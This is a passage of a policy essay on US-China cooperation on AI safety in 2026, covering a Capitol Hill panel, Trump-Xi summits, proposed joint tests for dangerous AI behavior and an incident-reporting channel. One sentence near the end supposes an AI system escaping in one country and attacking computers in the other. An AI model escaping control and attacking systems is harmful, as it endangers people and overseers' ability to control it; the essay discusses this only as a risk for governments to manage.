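Bernie Sanders brought this kind of contact into public view on April 29, 2026, with a panel on Capitol Hill. The Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Yi Zeng joined by video, and the American researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger took part in person. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) notes that two weeks later, after a summit in Beijing, Donald Trump said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". The panel probably didn't cause this, since Sanders is one of Trump's fiercest opponents and governments prepare summits over months. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, which had alarmed the White House in April, is a better explanation. The panel mainly showed Americans that some Chinese experts share their fears, which weakens the claim that China would never cooperate.

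Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, suggests that officials and outside experts from both countries jointly maintain a set of tests for dangerous AI behavior. This would give each side some practice checking the other's claims before either had to give anything up. He also proposes tracking AI agents that criminals or terrorists might release, which both governments already have reason to fear.

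The autumn talks went a little further. After a September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026).

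The two governments have started talking about mutual restraint, but neither has promised to slow down or let inspectors in. The incident channel may still be useful. If an AI system escapes in one country and attacks computers in the other, a quick explanation could stop officials from mistaking the attack for an act of war.

There is little evidence that public opinion influenced these talks. American voters had wanted guardrails for years, and Trump surely knew it, which may partly explain why he used that word. But nothing shows that he acted differently because of them, and the most detailed commitment reported was about military decisions, which had hardly come up in the midterm campaign. There is even less evidence on the Chinese side. Most of the elite students in the 2024 survey doubted that AI would be safe without cooperation between the two countries, but neither government has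 cited such opinions.

American polls on AI also mostly ask about rules for American companies. Verification would probably require Americans to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centers, and no major pollster seems to have asked about that.
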